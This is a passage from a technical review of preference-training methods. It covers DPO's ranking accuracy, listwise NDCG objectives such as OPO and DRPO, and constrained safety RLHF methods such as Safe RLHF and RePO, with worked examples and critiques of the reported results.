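Chen and colleagues also tested two of the models as they were before DPO. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after DPO, first with ordinary probabilities and then with log-probabilities averaged per token.

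| Test data | Zephyr 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, ordinary | 46.2% → 46.5% | 46.7% → 46.1% |
| HH-RLHF, per token | 49.5% → 50.9% | 51.8% → 51.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, ordinary | 41.5% → 42.1% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, per token | 54.5% → 54.3% | 53.2% → 53.4% |

These small changes don't prove that DPO failed on its own training data, because the developers may have trained the models on other pairs.

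Chen and colleagues used their formula to estimate the accuracy of a perfectly trained policy. The estimate requires knowing how the raters split, so they used AlpacaFarm's validation set, which has four votes per pair. They tried five values of β from 0.01 to 10 and took the median result for each model. These idealized accuracies ranged from 73% to 99%, 19 to 59 percentage points above the models' actual accuracies.

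The size of that gap is doubtful. The ideal policy is in effect fitted to the votes on every test pair, while the real models may not have been trained on them. Some of the idealized figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote as roughly a 1,000-to-1 split, so at β = 10 the formula adds at most 0.7 nats to any margin. The lowest idealized accuracy for Llama 2 Chat is 91%, but accuracy should stay near the 42% of Llama 2 7B, its presumed reference model, unless about half of all pairs have margins that small.

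Their own training runs are better evidence. They used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the main Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when the validation loss was lowest. Until then, the loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The other models and seeds gave similar results, but all the runs used the same dataset.

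### What later work confirmed and revised

Yuan and colleagues call the same mechanism "premature satisfaction". In their example, β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin is −1. The gradient weight has already fallen to 0.12, although the policy still favors the rejected response. They found that a better reference model helped, but even one that had itself gone through preference training favored the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

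Their method, HyPO, replaces m₀ with max(0, m₀). In the example, this raises the gradient weight to 0.73, and any misordered pair now has a loss of at least log 2. On two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, HyPO's scores were on average 41.2% higher than DPO's in relative terms. Yang and colleagues tested the same change on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had a win rate of 17.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% for their own method. They don't give a standard DPO score from the same judge, so we can't tell whether clipping m₀ improved on standard DPO in their test.

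Putting more weight on difficult pairs doesn't always help. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started from Chen and colleagues' finding and tried both raising and lowering DPO's weight on misranked pairs. Raising it gave worse results than DPO, while lowering it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.2% for DPO. This need not contradict HyPO, because *FocalPO* defines a misranked pair by the sign of m − m₀. If the policy has improved on a pair but still ranks the rejected response higher, *FocalPO* counts the pair as correct, whereas HyPO pushes it harder. Many of the pairs that move backward during training may be mislabeled.

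DPO can also reverse an order because a restricted policy fits the most common comparisons and fits the rest less well. This problem is unrelated to errors in the reference model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response the highest probability, 48%. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five of each other pair, it gives the best response the lowest probability, 21%.

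Some methods do improve the order. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trained several model families on ranked responses, and every method it tested raised the rank correlation with the target order. But the responses didn't always improve. A Llama 8B model trained with PL-DPO, which extends DPO to full rankings, won only 48.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the model it started from.

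### Ranking accuracy or win rate

Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because it motivated many preference-training methods, but they explicitly don't recommend it as a measure of model quality. One problem is that every additional token lowers a response's probability, while raters often prefer longer answers. The hardest pair in their Pythia experiments has a long, useful paragraph about VPN services as the preferred response and "You're welcome." as the rejected one. The reference model favors the short reply by 458 nats, but this gap is little evidence of what the model would write. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes much of the effect of length, but Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample from the resulting scores.

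A model can also rank the dataset's responses correctly and still write a response that isn't in the dataset. For example, people might always prefer A to B and B to C, while the dataset contains only the pair A and B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of C | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.645 |
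| Win rate against the original model | 50% | 32.5% |

Both the loss and the ranking accuracy improve, but the model now usually writes the worst response.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a formal version of this objection. They require an evaluation to give a higher score when people are more likely to prefer the model's response, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur, including how often the model writes each response. Only forms of win rate meet both requirements. These average the chance that people prefer the model's response to a competitor's, possibly after applying an increasing function to that chance. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second requirement because the model may almost never write the responses in the dataset.

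Zhang and Ranganath's argument also applies to the DPO loss. Even if developers sampled fresh responses from the current policy throughout training, a lower DPO loss would not guarantee a higher win rate, because the loss measures how well the policy predicts the raters' choices. They therefore advise choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of validation loss.

Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. They measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare 500 of the Pythia model's responses with the reference model's. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. In a second experiment, they multiplied m₀ in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved in the same direction when the factor was at least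 1.25, which strengthens the reference model's influence. Removing that influence makes pairs easier to reorder, but the influence also seems to protect the quality of what the model writes.

Optimizing win rate directly is also difficult. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with several objectives that do this, including RLHF, and many runs fell well short of what the theory predicted. On HH-RLHF data with β = 0.1, RLHF with a learned reward model reached a win rate of 69%. Replacing the learned model with the same judge that later scored the responses should have raised the win rate, but it was only 50%. Across all settings, the amount by which training reduced its loss predicted win rate better than the choice of objective did, so a surrogate that is easy to optimize can produce a higher win rate than one that is closer to the target.

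### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only under a condition that its derivation leaves unstated. With Δr for the true difference in reward between the two responses, the condition is

m₀ > −Δr/β for every pair.

Since the RLHF-optimal margin is m₀ + Δr/β, the condition requires the RLHF-optimal policy to order every pair correctly. If a pair violates the condition, DPO's target margin for it is negative, and they argue that DPO then optimizes for improvement over the reference model while RLHF optimizes for something else. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies with m₀ < m < 0, which have improved on the reference model but still favor the rejected response.

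The description of the failure is sound, but the condition doesn't determine whether DPO and RLHF agree. If the labels on each pair occur in Bradley–Terry proportions, Chen and colleagues' formula gives both methods the same optimum whether m₀ + Δr/β is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra works for either sign. They argue that the methods differ because DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows, which makes its optimum infinite while RLHF's is finite. This is true of any pair whose labels all favor the same response, whether or not the pair satisfies the condition. The condition does identify the pairs that the shared optimum leaves in the wrong order, and Yang and colleagues agree that RLHF makes this mistake too.

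Such pairs appear to be common. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The reference margins had a standard deviation of 47 nats, while Δr/β averaged only 0.2. That average implies a reward difference of 0.02, or raters splitting 50.5 to 49.5, which probably understates how clear the preferences were. But even with a 70–30 split, Δr/β would be only 8.5 nats, and about 39% of pairs would still violate the condition if the margins are roughly normally distributed.

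Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that favors larger policy margins. After an approximation, the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( β(m − m₀) − γ · [1/π₀(y⁺) + 1/π₀(y⁻)] ).

This loss also requires a margin, which grows as the reference model assigns the responses lower probability. With a large enough γ, the optimal policy provably orders every pair correctly. But the formula can't sensibly use the probabilities of whole responses. A response with log-probability −100 would contribute about 10⁴³ to the bracket, and every pair would have a gradient weight of essentially 1 whatever the value of γ. In the experiments, however, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 20.5% at γ = 0.1 and 28.4% at γ = 0.25, so the implementation probably normalizes for length.

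The main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 24.6% | 23.5% | 25.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.1% | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 28.9% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

The AlpacaEval differences are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. On Arena-Hard, CPO's 90% confidence interval lies just above DPO's but overlaps SimPO's.

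CPO's advantage was much larger with a deliberately bad reference model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO from that model on the remaining pairs. Length-controlled win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. More pairs also stayed in the undesirable region under DPO, as the theory predicts. But a larger margin also lets the policy move further from a bad starting point, as a smaller β would. The tests don't include DPO with a smaller β, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from CPO's particular margin.

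## Ranking whole lists with soft sorting

Many preference datasets contain four or more responses to each prompt, often with a quality score for each. Developers can split such a list into pairs and use a pairwise loss, but if all pairs have equal weight, a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as a swap at the top. Search-engine developers usually care more about the top, and they often judge a ranking by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards placing good items early. NDCG depends on a sort, so training on it requires a smooth version of sorting.

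### NDCG and its plateaus

Each response has a label ψ for its quality. The model gives each response a score, and software sorts the responses by score. The response in place r then contributes

(2^ψ − 1) / log₂(1 + r).

Each response contributes its gain multiplied by 1/log₂(1 + r), a discount for its rank r. NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the same sum for the ideal order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

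Suppose three responses have labels 2, 1 and 0. Their gains are 3, 1 and 0, and the discounts for the three places are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. In the ideal order, the discounted gains sum to 3.63. Swapping the bottom two responses gives an NDCG of 0.96, swapping the top two gives 0.80, and reversing the whole list gives 0.59.

If the model's scores for these responses are 2, 1 and 0, the NDCG is 1. It stays at 1 as the first score falls from 2 to 1.001, then drops to 0.80 when that score falls below 1 and the first two responses swap places. NDCG is constant between swaps, so its gradient there is zero.

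The lowest possible NDCG can be well above zero. In the paper on their method DRPO, Zhou, Wang and Yu show a list of eight answers to a question about card tricks, with labels from 0.84 to 0.19. The worst possible order of that list has an NDCG of 0.70, and a random order averages 0.84.

### Softening the sort

A sort can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if response j takes place i, and 0 elsewhere. Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, introduced NeuralSort, which replaces each row with a softmax, a set of positive weights that sum to one. For n responses with scores s, the weight of response j in row i is proportional to

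exp( [ (n + 1 − 2i) · s_j − Σ_k |s_j − s_k| ] / τ ).

The first term favors high scores in early rows and low scores in late ones. The second term penalizes responses whose scores are far from the others. In the middle row of an odd-length list, the first term is zero, so the median response gets the most weight. If the scores are evenly spaced with gap g, the bracketed value is highest for the response that belongs in place i, and it is lower by g, 4g, and 9g for responses one, two, and three places away.

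For the scores (2, 1, 0), the bracketed values in the first row are 1, 0 and −3. The full matrices are:

| Place | Weights at τ = 1 | Weights at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 |
| Second | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.36, 0.32 |
| Third | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 | 0.26, 0.35, 0.39 |

A smooth version of NDCG replaces the gain at each position with a weighted average of all the gains, taking the weights from that position's row in a matrix. Grover and colleagues prove that, if no scores are tied, the largest weight in each row marks the correct response for that position at any temperature. Software can therefore recover the exact order from the same matrix and calculate the true NDCG with almost no extra computation.

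NeuralSort's rows sum to one, but its columns need not. At τ = 1, the columns in the table sum to 0.95, 1.11 and 0.95, so the middle response gets more than one response's worth of weight. As a result, smooth NDCG can score a worse ranking above a better one. Suppose only one of three responses has any gain, and the model's scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. At τ = 1, smooth NDCG is 0.79 if the model ranks that response first and 0.81 if it ranks it second, although the true NDCG values are 1 and 0.63.

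Sinkhorn scaling corrects this by dividing each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeating until both sums are close to one. In the same example, the smooth values become 0.85 and 0.70, which ranks the two orders correctly. The combination of NeuralSort, Sinkhorn scaling and NDCG is called NeuralNDCG.

*SoftSort* (2020) uses a simpler formula that compares every score with the i-th largest one. The columns of its matrix need not sum to one either, and *SoftSort* argues that this property is not central to soft sorting. That is reasonable for recovering an order, but NDCG adds up gains, so it counts the gain of a response with a column sum of 1.11 1.11 times. Methods based on optimal transport treat sorting as an optimal assignment of scores to places and produce matrices whose rows and columns both sum to one. *PiRank* (2020), which applied NeuralSort to ranking metrics, notes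 a drawback of such matrices, which is that the largest entries of the first k rows may pick out fewer than k different items.

A differentiable sorting network is another way to get correct column sums. It first compares the scores in places 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then those in places 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, alternating for as many rounds as there are responses. An ordinary network swaps two scores if they are in the wrong order, while the soft version blends them using an S-shaped function of their difference. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) uses a version in which, with the steepness set to 1, the scores 2 and 1 become 1.94 and 1.06. Each soft swap is a matrix whose rows and columns sum to one, and products of such matrices keep that property.

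ApproxNDCG leaves out the matrix and smooths each response's rank. The rank of response j is one plus the number of responses that score higher, and ApproxNDCG replaces that count with a sum of sigmoids:

1 + Σ σ( α(s_i − s_j) ), summed over the other responses i.

Here α is an inverse temperature, so a larger α brings the smooth ranks closer to the true ones. At α = 1 the scores (2, 1, 0) have smooth ranks of 1.39, 2 and 2.61.

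### Score inflation

Multiplying all the scores by ten never changes their order, but it has the same effect on NeuralSort as dividing τ by ten. At τ = 10, changing the scores from (2, 1, 0) to (20, 10, 0) therefore turns the right-hand matrix in the table above into the left-hand one. With gains of 3, 1 and 0 and Sinkhorn scaling, the smooth NDCG changes as follows:

| Scores of the best, middle and worst response | τ | Smooth NDCG | True NDCG |
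|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 10 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The surrogate improves when correctly ordered scores move further apart and when incorrectly ordered scores move toward a tie. Neither change alters the ranking, so the surrogate can rise for a long time during training while the true NDCG stays the same.

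Whether the scores can keep growing depends on how the method defines them. With DPO's score, a tenfold increase requires the policy's log-ratios to grow tenfold, which a KL penalty discourages. If the penalty holds the scores near (2, 1, 0) at τ = 10, the smooth NDCG reaches only 0.81 even though the order is perfect. A developer who compares runs with different penalties could then mistake the effect of a stronger penalty for a worse ranking.

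When a penalty limits the scale of the scores, changing them on one prompt also leaves less room to change them on others. For a list of two responses, NeuralSort's weights reduce to σ(d/τ), the smooth step function, where d is the difference in score. Its slope is the same at d and −d, so slightly widening a correct gap of 3 improves the objective as much as narrowing an incorrect gap of 3 by the same amount. The logistic loss, by contrast, keeps a large gradient on pairs that are far out of order. Soft sorting gives little weight to large errors, which helps if the labels are wrong but makes real errors hard to correct.

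DPO-style scores are all tied at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model. Each response gets an equal weight in every row, and the smooth NDCG in the example is 0.78. The tied scores still give a useful gradient. If the slope of |x| at zero is set to zero, as is usual in software, the gradient for each response is proportional to its gain minus the list's average gain. In the example, the first update raises the best response's score and lowers the other two, the worst one most.

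If the model could adjust each score separately, that single small step would bring the true NDCG to 1 while the smooth surrogate was still close to 0.78. Any later gain in the surrogate would be inflation. Real models share parameters across prompts, so some lists stay out of order for longer. Inflation can also be useful here because, as with DPO's loss, getting these scores in the right order may not be enough to overcome the reference model's preference for a worse response.

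The initial tie can also distort the measured NDCG. Grover and colleagues define their sort so that tied items keep their original order. If the dataset lists the responses from best to worst, a developer who uses that rule will record a true NDCG of 1 before training begins.

### Listwise losses without a soft sort

LambdaRank keeps the pairwise logistic loss but multiplies each pair's loss by the difference in gain and the difference in discount between the two responses. The discounts come from the true current ranks and are treated as fixed weights, so no gradient has to pass through the sort. *LiPO* (2024) framed alignment as a listwise ranking problem and introduced this weighting to preference training. ListMLE uses the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which people choose the best response first, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

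Later work has often taken one of these routes. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) derives preference losses from both LambdaRank and ListMLE, and *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* applies Plackett–Luce to image generators. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) uses cross-entropy to match the policy's distribution over a list to a distribution of human preferences. If that target gives every response some probability, the loss is lowest at finite score differences, and inflating the scores further increases it.

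### Ordinal Preference Optimization

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists two alignment methods that use NDCG as a training objective, OPO and DRPO. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhao, Wang and Yin trained policies on NeuralNDCG with DPO's log-ratio as the score. They later renamed the method Permutative Preference Alignment.

For each prompt they combined four responses from UltraFeedback with five from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, then scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM. Each training list contains the two best responses, the two worst and four random ones from the rest. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B for one epoch and measured win rates against the fine-tuned starting models. The judges were a separate preference model, ArmoRM itself, and GPT-4 Turbo. The results for Qwen2-0.5B include DPO on every pair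 in the list and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss:

| Method | Preference model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| SLiC | 63.3% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 53.8% |
| LambdaRank | 62.3% | 59.0% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| ListMLE | 63.0% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 53.1% |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| OPO | 64.3% | 61.4% | 61.6% | 53.4% |

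OPO leads in three of the four columns, but always by less than one percentage point over the next-best method. The first two columns use 1,968 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On Mistral-7B, OPO averaged 80.9% over the four tests, compared with 80.7% for LambdaRank.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, where it led the best baseline by 0.5 to 1.4 points. They asked 20 people to judge 300 pairs of responses across three comparisons. The method's win rate was 68% against the fine-tuned model, 55% against DPO and 54% against LiPO. If each comparison had about 100 pairs, the leads over DPO and LiPO could be due to chance.

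Sinkhorn scaling made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Removing it lowered the preference-model win rate from 64.3% to 57.3%, below every other method in the table. Changing NDCG's gain or discount mattered much less. Using the label itself as the gain gave 63.5%, and other discount formulas gave 62.5% to 63.2%.

### The temperature that worked best

Zhao and colleagues settled on τ = 1 for OPO and α = 25 for ApproxNDCG. They report that win rates tended to fall as NeuralNDCG came closer to the true NDCG. In their five-item example, where neighboring scores are 0.2 apart, the top response gets only 40% of the first-place weight at τ = 1, so the best-performing setting was a loose approximation.

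Their experiments with β contain a second temperature test. NeuralSort depends on the scores only through s/τ, and the scores are proportional to β, so the OPO loss depends only on β/τ. Halving β is the same as doubling τ. The runs with different values of β at τ = 1 can therefore be read as runs with different temperatures at β = 0.1:

| β used, with τ = 1 | Equivalent τ at β = 0.1 | Preference model | ArmoRM |
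|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 59.6% | 55.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 58.4% | 57.7% |

Performance falls on both sides of the best setting, so a looser approximation is not always better. ApproxNDCG shows the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues note that the approximation's accuracy depends on the product αβ, although they also write that it decreases as α increases, which contradicts their formula. The preference-model win rate rose from 55.6% at αβ = 0.25 to 61.5% at 2.5, then fell to 56.6% at 25. For a list of two responses, ApproxNDCG at its best setting is 25 times as sharp per nat as OPO at its best setting.

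Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline at low temperatures. First, several responses in a list may be about equally good, so forcing them into a strict order can make good responses less likely. Second, a sharper surrogate has more plateaus, and they found that its gradients became spiky and discontinuous at low τ. Measuring the true NDCG at each temperature would help to separate these explanations. If NDCG rose while the win rate fell, NDCG would be a poor target for this data. If both fell, poor optimization would be the more likely cause.

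The OPO paper also argues that NDCG improves ranking accuracy more than DPO does because NDCG only requires preferred responses to have higher scores, while DPO maximizes the margin. NDCG itself ignores the size of the margin, but the smooth version at τ = 1 rewards wider margins too. In the paper's experiments, OPO corrected more of the pairs that the reference model had misordered than DPO or LiPO did. As with DPO, whether OPO corrected a pair still depended strongly on the size of the reference model's error.

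### Direct Ranking Preference Optimization

Zhou and colleagues built DRPO on a sorting network and called its smooth objective diffNDCG. They also replaced DPO's score with the response's average log-probability per token, plus a margin that depends on the response's place in the labeled order, minus β times a running average for responses in that place.

Because this score has no reference ratio, responses need not start with equal scores. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so inflation must come mostly from making the lower-ranked responses less probable. The running average can also make the scores rank responses differently from the policy's per-token probabilities. Suppose the best responses average −1.2 nats per token and the worst average −0.9. With the default β = 1 and before the margin, a best response at −1.0 scores 0.2 and a worst response at −0.9 scores 0. The scores are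 in the right order even though the worst response is more probable per token under the policy.

For the main experiments, they extended Anthropic's HH dataset to eight responses per prompt, six of them sampled from a fine-tuned Qwen1.5-4B, and labeled the lists with a reward model. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| Method | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
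|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| LiPO | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| PiRank | 26.1% | 50.7% |
| Fast Soft Sort (another relaxation) | 37.6% | 61.9% |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| PiRank with DRPO's score | 42.4% | 66.6% |

DRPO's advantage is larger than OPO's, although the paper gives an uncertainty of about five points for DRPO's result on the smaller model. Much of the improvement over PiRank seems to come from the new score, since PiRank's NeuralSort does nearly as well as the sorting network when it uses that score (last row). Using the NDCG objective instead of a cross-entropy loss on the sorting matrix also helped, raising the smaller model's win rate from 33.1% to 42.8%. DRPO had a smaller advantage on Mistral-7B trained with UltraFeedback, where its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 26.5%, compared with 25.3% for LiPO.

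The sorting network's steepness acts as an inverse temperature, but Zhou and colleagues report neither its value nor any test of different values. Their results therefore don't show whether DRPO also works best with a loose approximation.

### Whether true NDCG improved

Neither group reports true and smooth NDCG side by side during training. Zhao and colleagues plotted the two together only for the five-item list, whose scores they chose by hand. Their counts of corrected pairs show that some items changed order, but not how much of the improvement in smooth NDCG came from wider gaps between scores.

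Zhou and colleagues measured true NDCG at several checkpoints and compared it with the win rate according to a reward model. The correlation was 0.95 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.84 for the larger one. They conclude that diffNDCG aligns closely with the evaluation criteria, but they didn't include diffNDCG's own values in the comparison. Most of the reported p-values correspond to about eight checkpoints per model. Also, two quantities that both improve during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Plain ranking accuracy correlated with the win rate almost as strongly, at 0.95 and 0.81.

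## Replacing pass-or-fail safety rules with average and smoothed costs

A safety rule for a language model usually limits how often the model may give harmful responses. A developer might allow harmful responses to at most 1% of all prompts, or forbid them entirely for prompts about making weapons. To check such rules automatically, developers train a cost model, a network like a reward model that gives each response a number C, which is positive if the response is harmful and zero or negative otherwise. The first rule then limits the violation rate, P(C > 0) ≤ 0.01, and the second requires C ≤ 0 for every response to a prompt about making weapons. Both rules depend only on whether C is positive, but most training objectives for safety also depend on how far C is from zero.

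### Safe RLHF and the averaged rule

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models. They collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Their stated goal was to maximize the average reward while keeping C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so no amount of training makes this strict rule exactly true. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average,

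average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is an optional safety margin.

Training then maximizes the average reward minus λ · (average cost + d). The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. With η for a step size, the update is

ln λ ← ln λ + η · λ · (average cost + d).

If the average cost is above the limit, λ grows and training penalizes harmful responses more heavily. If the average is below the limit, λ shrinks and training shifts toward helpfulness.

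Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. According to human raters, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In a comparison judged by GPT-4, the adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalty weights. But the researchers also collected new labels in each round and, from the second round, added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, so the averaged rule accounts for only part of the improvement.

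### Ten responses under five measures

Suppose a model gives ten responses, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8. One in ten violates the rule, but the average cost is −0.1, so the model meets the averaged rule with d = 0. With λ = 1 and η = 0.01, the settings at the start of Safe RLHF's first round, the next update would lower the multiplier by about 0.1%.

Two common alternatives transform each response's cost before averaging. The hinge, max(C, 0), is zero for safe responses and equals the cost for unsafe ones. The sigmoid, σ(C/τ), is the smooth step function again, and its average is a smoothed violation count. The last two columns of the table show how fast each response's contribution changes with its cost.

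| Measure | Value | Slope at +8 | Slope at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average hinge | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid count, τ = 1 | 34% | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid count, τ = 0.1 | 10% | about 10⁻³⁴ | 0.0005 |

At τ = 1, the sigmoid count is more than three times the true rate because each safe response counts as 0.27 of a violation. Its slope is also about 590 times smaller on the severe violation than on each safe response, so training pushes the safe responses further below the threshold and barely changes the harmful one. Lowering τ to 0.1 corrects the count but makes this imbalance far worse. The hinge avoids the imbalance because its slope is 1 for every violation, however severe.

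All of the surrogates can improve while the violation rate stays at 10%. If nine safe responses each cost −1 and one harmful response costs +8, the average cost is −0.1. Moving the safe responses to −3 lowers the average to −1.9 and the sigmoid count at τ = 1 from 34% to 14%. The hinge stays at 0.8, but it falls to 0.1 if the harmful response moves to +1. That may be a real reduction in harm, though the response still breaks the rule. The average can also rank a policy with no violations below one that has them, since ten safe responses at −0.05 have a higher average cost than the original −0.1.

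The slopes matter when training differentiates through the cost, as it can with a fixed set of example responses. Safe RLHF and most of its successors use policy gradients, which need only the value of the penalty. If the batch average is the baseline, the 590-fold imbalance disappears, and the severe response gets nine times the weight of each safe one, in the opposite direction, whether the penalty is the raw cost, the hinge or the sigmoid. When safe responses differ in cost, however, the raw cost still rewards the model for making harmless responses even more harmless, and the lower average then leaves room for more violations elsewhere.

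### Safe prompts that offset unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the responses to two prompts have safety costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model counts as safe although half of its responses are harmful.

The method, RePO, replaces the average cost in the penalty with the average hinge. In theory this is equivalent to the strict rule, provided that the multiplier λ can grow without limit. The average hinge is never negative, so the multiplier never shrinks while violations continue. In practice the multiplier is capped, so a violation can still gain more reward than the penalty removes. With λ = 5, for example, a violation of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.5, so a response that gains 3 units of reward from it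 still has a net gain of 0.5. The implementation divides each batch in two, training the safe responses only for helpfulness and the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, built from separate DPO-style stages for helpfulness and safety. Both of these methods limit the average cost. A response counts as safe in this table if its cost is at most zero:

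| | Alpaca-7B, average cost | Alpaca-7B, safe | Llama3.2-3B, average cost | Llama3.2-3B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | −12.43 | 91.5% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF met the averaged rule by a wide margin, but 23% of its responses were violations. SACPO's average cost on that model was above zero, so its result isn't evidence of compensation.

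RePO also reached a much lower average cost on Llama3.2-3B, so some of its advantage there may come from a heavier penalty. The Alpaca-7B results are a fairer test of the hinge because the two average costs are similar, and RePO still has fewer than half as many violations, 3.9% against 9.4%. However, the Safe RLHF model in that comparison was a public release with its own training history. Peng and colleagues ran a more direct test, starting from a model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the averaged rule did not make it safer, while training with the hinge reduced the number of unsafe responses.

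These percentages come from the same cost model used in training. On other prompts, GPT-4 rated 69% of RePO's Llama3.2-3B responses safe, compared with 46% for Safe RLHF. RePO's advantage holds under this different judge, but the violation rates are much higher.

### Stricter names for limits on averages

The penalty can differ greatly depending on whether the hinge is applied to each response or to the average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the average. In the ten-response example, the hinge of the average is max(−0.1, 0) = 0, so there is no penalty, while the average of the hinges is 0.8. The paper acknowledges that its method, CS-RLHF, enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". It argues that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the single worst violation. RePO's average of hinges is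 an intermediate option, since it depends on all the violations.

Compensation is weaker in CS-RLHF than in this example because its cost model is a classifier with a sigmoid output, which keeps every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost is then a smoothed violation count, like the 34% in the table, and a very safe response can offset a harmful one only by adding a cost close to zero.

CS-RLHF uses a fixed λ. Its main theorem is that if rewards have magnitude at most R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the average limit by no more than ε. This threshold for λ is correct for rewards between 0 and R_max. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ has to be twice as large, since a violation can then raise the reward by up to 2R_max. In the experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial instead of setting it from R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover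 the trained models.

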